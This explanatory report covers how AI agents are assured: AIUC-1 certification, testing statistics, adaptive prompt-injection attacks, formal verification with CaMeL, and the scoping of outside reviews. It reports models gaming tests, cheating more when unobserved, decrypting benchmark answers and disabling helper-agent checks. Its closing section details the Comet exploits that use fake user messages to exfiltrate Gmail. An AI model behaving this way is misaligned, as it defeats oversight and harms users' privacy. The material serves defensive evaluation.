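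AIUC does not appear to publish a pass mark. Sigman describes the tests without giving one, and Zeltser doesn't mention one. According to CFO Dive, a KPMG executive said that the tests of aIQ Capture found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The tests may still have found less serious ones. A buyer who sees only an AIUC-1 certificate can't tell whether AIUC would accept an agent that failed to resist about one attack in forty, as Fable 5.1 did without its safeguards.

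The audit comes last, and the auditors describe it differently. Sensiba says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, the British standards body, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. These may be the same job, but an auditor who reads the code can catch problems that don't show up in policies, so a buyer should check the report to see what the auditor examined.

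The auditor judges whether the evidence conforms to the standard and writes the report, and AIUC then issues the certificate. Sigman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations, while CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives a range of five to ten. Both estimates are shorter than the observation period alone for Fragment's SOC 2 report, which lasted three months.

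A certificate lasts twelve months. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, but the full audit happens only once a year. If a vendor stopped enforcing its approval rules in the second month, outsiders might not learn of it until renewal unless a quarterly retest exposed the change. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers may also want to ask what happens to the certificate when an agent does badly on a retest. Neither Zeltser nor Sigman mentions a rule for suspending it.

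### Prompt injection and tool calls

Three requirements apply directly to the hostile email. The first, B001, is adversarial testing by a third party. *Security*, an unofficial summary on aiuc1.pages.dev, describes it as quarterly red-teaming against prompt injection, data poisoning and jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its rules. A report from the outside testers would be the natural evidence of compliance. For a mail agent, the testers would send messages with planted instructions and record what the agent did, but only if the vendor included the mailbox in what it submitted.

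Vendors can prepare for B001 by testing their own agents, but they can't satisfy it by themselves. *AIUC-1 Pre-Certification*, the page of an open-source kit for such testing, offers 209 security tests and advertises 100% coverage of the security domain. It names four requirements in that domain, while the unofficial summary counts nine, so the percentage presumably refers only to the requirements that the kit can test.

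The second requirement, D003, is to restrict unsafe tool calls through limits in the harness that apply whatever the model outputs. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Reliability Controls*, a ready-made set of rules for this domain, is an example of what a vendor might show an auditor. The rules detect attempts to use unauthorised tools, block consequential actions that no person has approved, flag unusually frequent tool calls and prevent unauthorised transfers of data between systems. If a mail agent's harness makes the user confirm each new outside address, an auditor can find that rule in the configuration and check the logs for messages the harness held back.

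The third, D004, requires a third party to test the tool calls. The text reproduced on myctrl.tools, another unofficial site, makes this testing mandatory every three months. The vendor must appoint qualified assessors and keep records of their qualifications and independence. Their report must cover the risks they tested, their methods and findings, and the progress of improvements. That text sets no maximum number of successful attacks, so, read literally, a report of several serious failures could satisfy D004 as long as the vendor recorded what it was doing about them.

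For the hostile email, B001 tests whether the agent obeys it, D003 requires a safeguard to stop the forwarding if it does, and D004 tests whether that safeguard works. These requirements address the attack much more directly than anything in SOC 2, and a vendor can't avoid them by leaving prompt injection off its list of risks.

### Requirements that documents can meet

Much of AIUC-1 has nothing to do with attacks. ai-era.pages.dev lists four labels for evidence: legal, technical, operational and third-party. Only third-party evidence involves an outsider testing the agent. Under accountability, CompliancePoint lists duties such as documenting the laws that apply, setting up a quality management system, keeping logs and telling users that they are dealing with an AI. Documents or records are the right evidence for most of these, because attacking the agent won't reveal, for example, whether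 the company has worked out which laws it must obey.

The society domain is more doubtful. Its requirements for guardrails against the use of AI in cyber-attacks and against catastrophic misuse are both worded "implement *or document*", so a vendor might meet them with a page about guardrails whose strength nobody has measured. Zeltser singles out this domain and the safety domain because documentation alone can satisfy some of their judgement-based controls, and he tells buyers to ask for the specific testing behind them. The safety domain also includes outside tests for harmful output, so the amount of testing will vary by requirement.

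Some security requirements fall in between. B002 covers monitoring for suspicious input, with detection rules that the vendor updates every quarter, and B005 covers filtering input in real time. An auditor can confirm from settings and logs that a filter is running, but the buyer needs the B001 results to know whether it stops a well-written hostile email. The certificate covers all of these requirements together, so a buyer has to read the auditor's report to find out which ones were verified by tests.

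### The case for AIUC-1

The best thing about AIUC-1 is that someone other than the vendor repeatedly attacks the agent itself. Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* argues that vendors constantly update models and adjust prompts, so a pass from a year ago is weak evidence about today's system. Fieldguide has a certificate to promote, but the point is right. If a vendor changed its prompts every week, the version listed on a Common Criteria certificate would be out of date almost at once.

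The standard changes too. New attacks can be added to the tests within months, while the criteria of the general schemes take years to revise. These changes make certificates harder to compare, since two agents certified six months apart may have faced different requirements as well as different attacks.

In 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consulted on the use of AI in finance. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* favours functionally independent reviewers for assurance, conclusions about a specific deployment and regular renewal of the evidence. AIUC-1 does well on the last two, but its critics focus on independence.

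### Who accredits the auditors

Accreditation by an outside authority could address some of that criticism, but sources disagree about whether AIUC-1 has it. Zeltser says AIUC itself accredits the auditors of AIUC-1. ai-era.pages.dev instead names the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US authority that accredits certifiers, but this looks like a confusion with ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman describes itself as the first ANAB-accredited certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 and, separately, as the first "authorized auditor" of AIUC-1. Sensiba's ANAB accreditation is also for ISO/IEC 42001. Both firms' descriptions of themselves are consistent with Zeltser's account.

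Sensiba began with provisional accreditation and a witness audit, in which an observer watches the auditors at work, and announced full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026). However, the accreditation still comes from the owner of the scheme, so a vendor's claim that an "accredited auditor" examined its agent against AIUC-1 means less than it would for an ISO/IEC certificate.

### One company in most of the roles

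Auditors have their own reasons to be lenient. The vendor chooses the audit firm, and Zeltser notes that firms compete for repeat business, which could affect how closely they look at the evidence. The same complaint applies to SOC 2, but AIUC-1 differs in how many of the other roles AIUC holds.

| Role | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | AIUC | ISO and IEC |
| Helps the applicant prepare | AIUC | A consultant, if anyone; the certifier may not |
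| Attacks the agent | AIUC | Nobody has to |
| Audits the evidence | An audit firm that the vendor chooses | A certification body that the applicant chooses |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC | The same certification body |
| Accredits the auditor or certifier | AIUC | An outside authority such as ANAB |
| Sells insurance that depends on the certificate | AIUC | Nobody, as part of the scheme |

Another critic, Zack Korman, argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step, as Zeltser reports. AIUC gains from each certificate, so it has a reason to write requirements that vendors can meet, to test leniently and to authorise auditors who don't cause trouble. Each certified vendor is also a possible insurance customer. Zeltser compares the scheme to credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial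 crisis.

Applicants pay for nearly all certification, so the fee can't be the only source of conflicts of interest. Under ISO/IEC 27001 and Common Criteria, different bodies write the standard and issue the certificates, and an outside authority oversees the issuers. Under AIUC-1, the audit firm is the only party separate from AIUC, and it needs AIUC's permission to do the work.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because a successful attack on a weak agent that AIUC had certified and insured would cost it money. Rating agencies before 2008 had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) goes further, arguing that an underwriter that prices the risk of jailbreaks and data leaks will discipline vendors faster than any framework document, and that agents nobody will insure cannot be deployed. AIUC had by then raised $40 million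 on roughly this idea.

The strength of this reply depends on the details of the insurance. Young insurance businesses often pass most of the risk to larger insurers, and AIUC loses money only on the risk it keeps. A vendor can presumably hold a certificate without buying a policy, in which case a failure would do some harm to AIUC's reputation but wouldn't lead to a claim. A policy that excluded prompt injection would give AIUC no financial reason to test for it properly. Certification also brings in money now, while large losses may be rare and years away. The incentive is probably real, but it doesn't replace a second organisation with the power to say no.

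A buyer can ask the vendor whether the certified agent is insured, who would pay a claim and what the policy excludes. Neely suggests similar questions. Good cover for the specific attack the buyer fears gives better evidence than the certificate alone, because someone would lose money if that attack succeeded.

### Adoption and the AICPA offering

The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a certificate, according to Aguardic. UiPath, which sells office automation software, followed in March 2026, and Fieldguide in May. By the time KPMG's aIQ Capture received its certificate in August, the coding companies Cursor and Lovable, the legal AI company Harvey and the customer service agent Fin also had theirs. The latest is BlackLine, which sells accounting software, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.

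These are substantial companies, but certification is still at an early stage. Fieldguide announced that it was the first audit platform to be certified, KPMG the first Big Four accounting firm, and BlackLine the first financial operations platform, though it is easier to be first when few competitors have applied. KPMG's certificate covers one named platform, so it gives no assurance about any other agent the firm uses. The KPMG executive quoted by CFO Dive said that not every agent needs independent certification, and that testing should be proportionate to an agent's purpose, authority and access.

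AIUC-1 has gained some credibility from its association with AICPA. Bramwell reported that AICPA joined AIUC in October 2026 in a combined offering, which the partners call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 covers matters such as staff access to the servers, while AIUC-1 covers how the agent behaves under attack. It works only if the SOC 2 review covers the same agent that AIUC tested.

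"Comprehensive" and "independent" are the partners' own words. AICPA's professional rules for accountants add some discipline that AIUC-1 lacked. But combining the two reports does not by itself remove any of AIUC's roles, and AICPA now has an interest in the scheme's success, as do the accounting firms that will sell the work.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has added AIUC-1 certificates to its STAR Registry, a public list of security assessments. Buyers can check there that a certificate exists without relying on the seller's website, which may still show a badge after the certificate is no longer valid. The listing is not a separate assessment of the agent. The Alliance also helped to develop AIUC-1, according to Sensiba.

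### Rivals

No rival certificate made specifically for agents seems to have a comparable list of holders as of December 2026. The nearest alternative is a certification for the security of AI systems in general from HITRUST, a US organisation best known for security certificates in healthcare. Under one of its requirements, organisations seeking certification must evaluate at least twice a year whether the models they produce need extra protection against poisoned training data and evasion, meaning inputs designed to make a model err. Assessors use a rubric to score the policies and procedures for this. A company that builds a mail agent on another firm's model doesn't produce a model, so this requirement would barely apply to it.

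## What can testing and proof not establish about an agent?

AIUC-1 at least ensures that someone attacks the agent, but it is harder for a buyer to know what to conclude when the attacks fail. If a vendor reports that its mail agent received 5,000 hostile emails and obeyed none of them, that is a good result, but successful attacks could still be more likely than most readers would guess.

### What a clean run of tests allows

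Assume that each hostile email has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. A single email then fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run is very unlikely. By the usual convention, a tester rules out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. The largest value left is the one for which

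(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

For 5,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.06%. An agent at that limit would obey about 60 of every 100,000 hostile emails, and an attacker who wrote to a thousand inboxes would have a 45% chance of at least one success. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 5,000 trials can't show whether it is. The limit means that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 5,000 trials. It is commonly misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit.

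| Clean trials | Example | 95% upper limit | Successes per 100,000 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser scenarios, counting each once | 2.3% | 2,300 |
| 200 | Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 1,100 | Claude Fable 5.1 in a browser with auto mode on | 0.27% | 270 |
| 5,000 | The mail agent above | 0.06% | 60 |
| 300,000 | None | 0.001% | 1 |

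Cutting the upper limit on the attack success rate to a tenth takes ten times as many trials, so very low rates soon require too many trials to demonstrate. A single success in 5,000 attempts raises the limit to about 0.095%. The same arithmetic applies when a developer repeats an attack to check a fix. If 900 tests, roughly the number KPMG reported for its certificate, produced no successful attacks, the limit would be 0.33%.

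These figures are too optimistic if the trials are not independent. Anthropic made its 1,100 browser attempts in only 110 environments, and the successes without safeguards all occurred in ten of them, so attempts in the same environment tend to have the same result. If the repeats added no information, the clean run with auto mode on would count as only 110 trials, and the limit would be 2.7%. The right limit is probably between 0.27% and 2.7%. Likewise, a vendor that sends 5,000 copies of one email learns little about other emails.

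The bound also assumes that the test emails are a random sample of the emails the agent will meet in use, and it can be far too low if they aren't. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, which gives a bound of 1.5% on its success rate. In a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts against the same model succeeded, more than ten times that bound.

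### Attackers who adapt

Attackers deliberately look for whatever the test set left out, and they can study a defence before they choose an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve recent defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, adapting its methods to each one. Most of the attacks ran automatically, using feedback from each attempt to improve the next. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. It checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring.

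Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that work by adding to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set, but they let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Of the four separate filters that scan text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls, failed 76% of the time against an attacker with no knowledge of it and 95% of the time against one that knew its design.

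On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. An automated test suite will therefore probably miss some attacks that a determined person would find, at least with the tools of 2025.

The 90% figure is not a forecast for a commercial agent. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power, and their automated attack on the filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which real outsiders seldom see. They tested whether each defence could fail, not what resources an attacker would need. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages aren't a fair way to rank them. Still, a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of known attacks was almost no help in predicting how a defence would hold up against someone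 trying to get round it.

Commercial agents in 2026 resist attacks much better than those research designs did, but they show the same pattern. In June, Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. On the company's adaptive coding test, with 200 attempts per scenario, attack success rates were 0.41% for Mythos 5 and 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8, according to a summary of the system card by Digital Applied (2026).

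By September, Gray Swan's newest attacker succeeded in more than half of its coding attempts on Fable 5.1 without probes, always through the fallback, Opus 4.8. The scenarios and settings may have changed between the two tests, so the results are not directly comparable, but a better attacker is the most likely explanation for such a large rise. The earlier rate of 2.09% was not a fixed property of Opus 4.8, and within three months it was far too low.

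### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary software normally runs the same way in a test as in real use. A language model may not, because it can infer from an oddly tidy mailbox, or from a tempting file left in plain view, that it is probably being tested. Models often write that they recognise a test and speculate about its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). Assessors can look for such remarks in a model's written reasoning, but this may get harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from pre-release tests, that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

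Recognising a test matters because some models then behave differently. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more, so some of its good behaviour had come from its suspicion.

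*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar result from an environment that tempts models to cheat on a task. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate near zero in most environments of peralice's own benchmark, then exploited a badly designed scoring rule in an ordinary programming task.

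Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations, which were long tasks containing warnings, restrictions or obstacles, with how they made comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was widest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. A model's belief about the purpose of a test therefore seems to matter more than whether it has noticed the test.

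Nobody can yet apply a standard correction for a model's awareness that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 links this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour. According to Ivanov, a forum writer who cites the Opus 4.6 system card, the outside evaluation firm Apollo Research gave that model's awareness as one reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend.

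A test of skill can also give a misleading result if the agent recognizes the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure facts on the web, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A security test would have the same weakness if the agent could access the scoring program or the list of planted emails.

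A model that suspects the hostile email is a test might take special care with the planted instructions, which would make the measured rate of successful attacks too low. It might also follow them because it believes the attack is harmless, which would make the rate too high. Strictly, the vendor's 5,000 clean trials apply only to mailboxes that look to the model like the test mailbox. Testing on a copy of a real mailbox, with private details removed, would be better than testing on an invented one, and comparing the results with records from actual use would be better still. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluation and production directly.

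### Safe parts in an unsafe combination

Testers often examine the parts of an agent separately because it is cheaper, but this can't establish that the parts are safe together. Suppose a mail agent has one tool that reads the user's inbox and another that updates a notes page shared with customers. The reading tool can't send anything out, and the notes tool has no access to private data, so each passes its own test. But an attacker can send an email telling the agent to copy the inbox into the shared notes, even though both tools work as designed. The same problem appeared in the coding tests of Fable 5.1, where a report on that model alone would have missed every attack that succeeded through its fallback.

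A bug can also lie in the order of several steps, even when each step is valid. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, uses AI agents to search its code for bugs. The agents do poorly on these multi-step bugs, which Baxevanis calls the most expensive bugs there are. The foundation's team therefore uses the agents to suggest suspicious sequences, then runs the sequences in a separate test program that tracks the system's state.

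No tester can try every sequence of tool calls. An agent with 20 tools can call three different tools in 6,840 possible sequences, and running 5,000 clean trials on each would take more than 34 million trials, even without varying the emails. Testers have to choose which sequences to try, usually by identifying which tools bring in outsiders' text, which can reach private data and which can send something out.

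Monitoring has the same problem. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after incidents, then rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. Checking only whether each action is allowed doesn't reveal what the actions are leading to, so the attack on the shared notes would pass such a check at every step.

### What proof can add

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem because it covers every case the specification describes, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It needs an exact rule and a system simple enough to analyse, and neither is available for a language model. To prove that a model never follows planted instructions, someone would first have to define exactly which sentences in an email count as an outsider's orders, but "please forward this to the whole team" could be an attack or a colleague's ordinary request. Formal verification is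 better suited to the harness, because an engineer can state a rule such as "no message goes to a new address without the user's confirmation" and analyse the code that enforces it.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, puts more of the security into ordinary code. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model reads the user's request, which is treated as trusted, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and other untrusted material and only fills in values that the plan requires, such as a client's name. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy that allows or denies the call based on those labels.

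If a user asks this agent to summarise the inbox, the plan contains no step that sends mail. The hostile email reaches only the second model, which can't send mail. The attacker has a better chance if the user asks the agent to forward a report to an address mentioned in a message, because the hostile email might trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. But that address is then labelled as coming from an untrusted message, and the policy can block its use.

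CaMeL applies its policies while the plan runs. That is enforcement rather than proof, and the original CaMeL paper listed the lack of formal treatment as a limitation. CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan starts. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them, then uses a model checker, a program that examines all the paths through such a system. (The "model" here is a mathematical description and has nothing to do with a language model.) One of its rules for payments is

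AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "in every state on every path". The rule is that the agent never sends money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample and the planning model tries to repair the plan. No tool has run yet, so no action needs to be undone.

Rules can also refer to earlier actions. For example, "Never write to the shared notes after reading private mail" would catch the combination of tools described above, which a check on single actions would miss. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, which keeps the set of states finite. This assumption blocks some safe plans, but the check still accounts for possible rule violations across repetitions.

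### What the proof depends on

A proof shows only that software meets its specification, which may leave out something important. Baxevanis warns that a proof can succeed because the statement is trivially true, or weaker than the property the engineer had in mind. A mail agent's developer might prove that the "send" tool never runs without approval, but overlook a separate "reply" tool. Another developer might prove that a sandbox blocks every outgoing channel except email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can still send sensitive data out of such a sandbox in a plausible-looking email, and recommends adding CaMeL's finer checks on where the data came from. But neither CaMeL nor CaMeLoT guarantees that the second model reads untrusted text correctly, so a hostile email might still put a false payment date in the user's summary.

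The mathematical description also has to treat the right things as untrusted. Both CaMeL and CaMeLoT trust the user's and the developer's prompts and the output of some tools. Reco's attack on a sales agent used a note planted in a customer record. If an engineer labels the customer database as trusted because the company owns it, the checker will approve the plan and the attack will still work. The proof is valid, but it relies on an incorrect label. An outside reviewer who knows how records get into the database is more likely than the model checker to catch that error.

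Finally, the software that customers run has to match the description. Baxevanis writes that the Ethereum Foundation's agents found more bugs in formally verified code than in mature, heavily audited code, because the proof covers a model that the deployed program is only assumed to match. CaMeL's use of Python makes the match harder to establish, because a running Python program can change the types of its values, or even inspect and alter itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that such features prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. A proved permission check also has to run. Anthropic found rare cases of its model launching helper agents with the checks disabled, and even a valid proof about those checks would have given no protection in those cases.

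These conditions are demanding, but each gives a reviewer something much more definite to examine than guesses about what future attackers will try. The reviewer can read the specification, question every "trusted" label and ask how the developer knows that the running code is the code in the proof.

### What testing does support

Testing is worth paying for even though attackers can adapt, models can recognise tests and safe parts can be unsafe in combination. One reason is that failures are conclusive. A single hostile email that makes the agent forward private mail proves, without statistics, that the weakness exists in that version and configuration, provided that someone else can reproduce it. Baxevanis holds the foundation's agents to the same standard and accepts a bug only when a person who didn't write the report reproduces the failure against the real code.

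Tests can also support comparisons made under equal conditions. OpenAI lists these among the three kinds of claim that an evaluation can test, along with whether a model can do something at all and how well a safeguard holds up. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives an example. In the browser tests, safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 from 80.41% to 7.43%. Without safeguards, one attack in 148 succeeded against the later Mythos Preview, and the gap between the two models is too wide to be due to chance. A stronger attacker would probably do better against both models and might narrow the gap, but a buyer choosing between them has good reason to prefer the later one.

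The zero-failure bound is also useful if the claim specifies which attacks were tested. Many attackers send known attacks to thousands of people, and a fixed test set may be a fairly representative sample of those attacks. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider filters worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. A company with valuable secrets and patient attackers needs stronger evidence.

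A failed search for weaknesses is stronger evidence when the searchers were skilled and tried hard. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should try as hard as they can to break a defence, and that the most a test can then show is that they failed. Baxevanis also treats a hard search that finds nothing as a real result. Two weeks of work by skilled attackers who knew the defences and could adapt to them is much better evidence than two weeks spent replaying an old list of attacks, but readers can't tell the two apart unless the report describes the effort.

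There is also some evidence that good tests predict behaviour in use. OpenAI built adversarial evaluations from failures it had seen in its own long-running agents, and found that improving results on them led to safer behaviour in production. The company is reporting on its own system, and tests drawn from past incidents presumably work best against similar ones. Still, the finding suggests that the source of a test matters a great deal. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, because each has shortcomings.

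Even a well-designed attack set can give misleading results if the agent passes for the wrong reason. OpenAI wants reports to explain how the evaluators checked for refusals that hide the behaviour under test, and for shortcuts that earn credit without showing that behaviour. A mail agent that refuses to open anything unusual would pass the test on all 5,000 hostile emails but be useless at its job. Testers can catch this by mixing in ordinary messages, including some with legitimate requests to forward a file, and reporting how many the agent handled properly.

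For the mail agent, a sensible developer would use both proof and testing. Proof suits the rule that every new outside address needs confirmation, because the rule is exact and ordinary code enforces it. Tests are the only way to find out how often the model tries to send something it shouldn't, and whether people read the address in the confirmation window before they click.

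## How does the scope of an external review limit what it shows?

Even skilled reviewers can report only on what they had the time, access and permission to test. The scope of a review defines those limits by specifying the versions, components, configurations, methods and dates it covers, and what it leaves out. The developer and the reviewers agree on the scope, usually before any buyer is involved.

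### How the two sides agree on a scope

The developer often starts by filling in a questionnaire. Atlassian's *Penetration Test Scoping Template for Marketplace Apps* (2025), written for developers who sell add-ons for its products, covers what the app does, what data it handles, which outside domains it contacts and what kinds of user it has. It also covers earlier findings, major changes since the last test and any areas the developer considers risky. A developer who has never had a test must guess what a hacker would want from the app. The only question about AI is what the AI does, so a developer could complete the template without naming the model or saying what its tools are allowed to do. Reviewers of an agent therefore need to ask for more.

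The two sides then fit the work to the budget and write rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, when they may do it and when they must stop. *Penetration Testing*, a page from a North Carolina state testing service, allows a week for this, followed by a week of testing and a week of reporting. Clients name the authorised systems, the testing hours, a contact for urgent findings and the "stop conditions". For a mail agent, testers might have to stop if the agent writes to a real customer.

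*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that the authorisation for a test must specify which of the AI's behaviours the testers may challenge, as well as which servers and accounts they may attack. Otherwise the testers may only try to break into the infrastructure and miss the main ways to make the AI fail. The developer of a mail agent would have to write down what the agent must never do, such as forward private messages to strangers, and let the reviewers try to make the agent do it.

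ZwillGen, a law firm that tests AI systems, wants reviews to cover the whole design, including the harness, tools, permissions, accumulated context and environment. SRLabs, a security firm, also checks which secrets the agent's process can read and whether one session can write something that influences the next one. Both firms sell this work and gain from wider scopes, but the attack that copied an inbox into shared notes would get past any review that examined the two tools separately.

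### An invented review and its scope record

Suppose a software company sells an agent to online shops. The agent can read support mail, look up orders, save notes about customers, issue refunds of up to $100 without approval, and book calls through a calendar tool. The company hires two outside specialists to review release 2.3 from 1 to 12 June 2026. A good scope record would contain these entries.

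| Item | Entry for the refund agent | Likely error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | Release 2.3, with its build number | Applying the results to a release the reviewers never saw |
| Model version | One fixed version, with no fallback to another model | Crediting one model with another's resistance to attack |
| System prompt | Full text of the agent's standing instructions | Assuming that a shop's own instructions would hold up equally well |
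| Tools and permissions | Order lookup, notes, refunds up to $100 without approval | Trusting a tool or a higher limit that was not switched on |
| Test environment | A copy with invented orders and a stand-in for the payment provider that accepts every request | Believing that the reviewers saw the real payment safeguards work |
| Accounts supplied | Two customers and one support worker, no administrator | Believing that they tested what a stolen administrator account could do |
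| Methods | Reading the harness code; writing hostile emails and adapting them | Mistaking an automated scan for a skilled attack |
| Effort | 20 person-days | Mistaking a quick look for a thorough search |
| Dates | 1 to 12 June 2026 | Assuming that the reviewers knew about later attacks |
| Assumptions | Support staff are honest; the payment provider refuses to pay back more than the customer paid | Treating something the reviewers took for granted as something they checked |
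| Exclusions | The payment provider and the calendar tool | Taking silence about a component as a good result |

The model version and system prompt are easy to overlook because a developer can change either without releasing new code. The dates can also mislead if the record doesn't state the effort, since "1 to 12 June" could mean one person working part-time or a team of ten. The security firm Trail of Bits prints the person-weeks on the cover of every report it publishes. Its *Every part of the report does a job* calls that figure the most important number for weighing a finding, and it probably matters even more when there are no findings.

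One way to check a scope record is to ask whether a second team could reconstruct the review from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, sets a similar standard, under which other auditors with the full report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

The record should also cover what the reviewers did, which may differ from the plan. In the invented review, they planned to test images attached to emails but ran out of time. They list the untested images separately from the exclusions, because nobody had agreed to leave them out. They also record five findings.

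| Finding | Severity | Weakness in release 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| F-1 | High | A hostile email can make the agent refund an order that does not qualify |
| F-2 | High | The harness applies the $100 limit to each refund, so several small refunds on one order avoid approval |
| F-3 | Medium | The order lookup accepts any order number, so one customer can obtain another's address |
| F-4 | Medium | Text from one customer's email can enter the agent's notes and affect other customers' requests |
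| F-5 | Low | The log does not show which email led to a refund |

The severity of F-2 depends on the assumption that the payment provider refuses to refund more than the customer paid. If that is true, an attacker can take at most the price of the order, but otherwise the loss could be much larger. The reviewers couldn't check this because the stand-in accepted everything.

### The review of Perplexity's Comet

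Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant. The assistant can read the page a user is viewing, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Before Comet's launch, Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to attack these features. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the work, which took place in April 2025.

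The reviewers first divided the product into two "trust zones". The user's computer held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers ran the chat and agent sessions. The reviewers then traced how the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history could move data between the zones, which showed them what to attack. An assistant that works in a user's browser can open whatever the user is logged in to, including Gmail.

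The reviewers found four prompt injection techniques that worked: instructions on how to summarise a page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake requests from the user. They built five exploits from these, often combining them. In all five, a user asked the assistant to summarise a page the attacker controlled, and the user's emails ended up on the attacker's server.

In the simplest "fragments" exploit, the page was presented as a text in three parts, with instructions for the assistant to fetch each part and send them all to an address that would join them. The address of the first part redirected to Gmail, so the assistant fetched the emails as if they belonged to the article. It then added them to the web address it had been told to visit, and visiting that address sent them to the attacker. Another exploit used two pages. The first contained a fake user message that directed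 the assistant to the second page and authorised it to share personal information with that site. The second page contained a request for the emails.

A third exploit worked only because the reviewers had accidentally misspelled three words in a fake warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Small changes in wording can therefore reverse a result, and a change of model presumably could too.

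#### What the public account leaves out

Trail of Bits' post does not give the browser version, the model version, the system prompt, the effort spent on the review, any exclusions, or the number of attempts each exploit needed. The private report may well contain most of this, but it does not appear to be public. Readers can still conclude that the April 2025 version had these weaknesses, but not much about anything the post doesn't mention.

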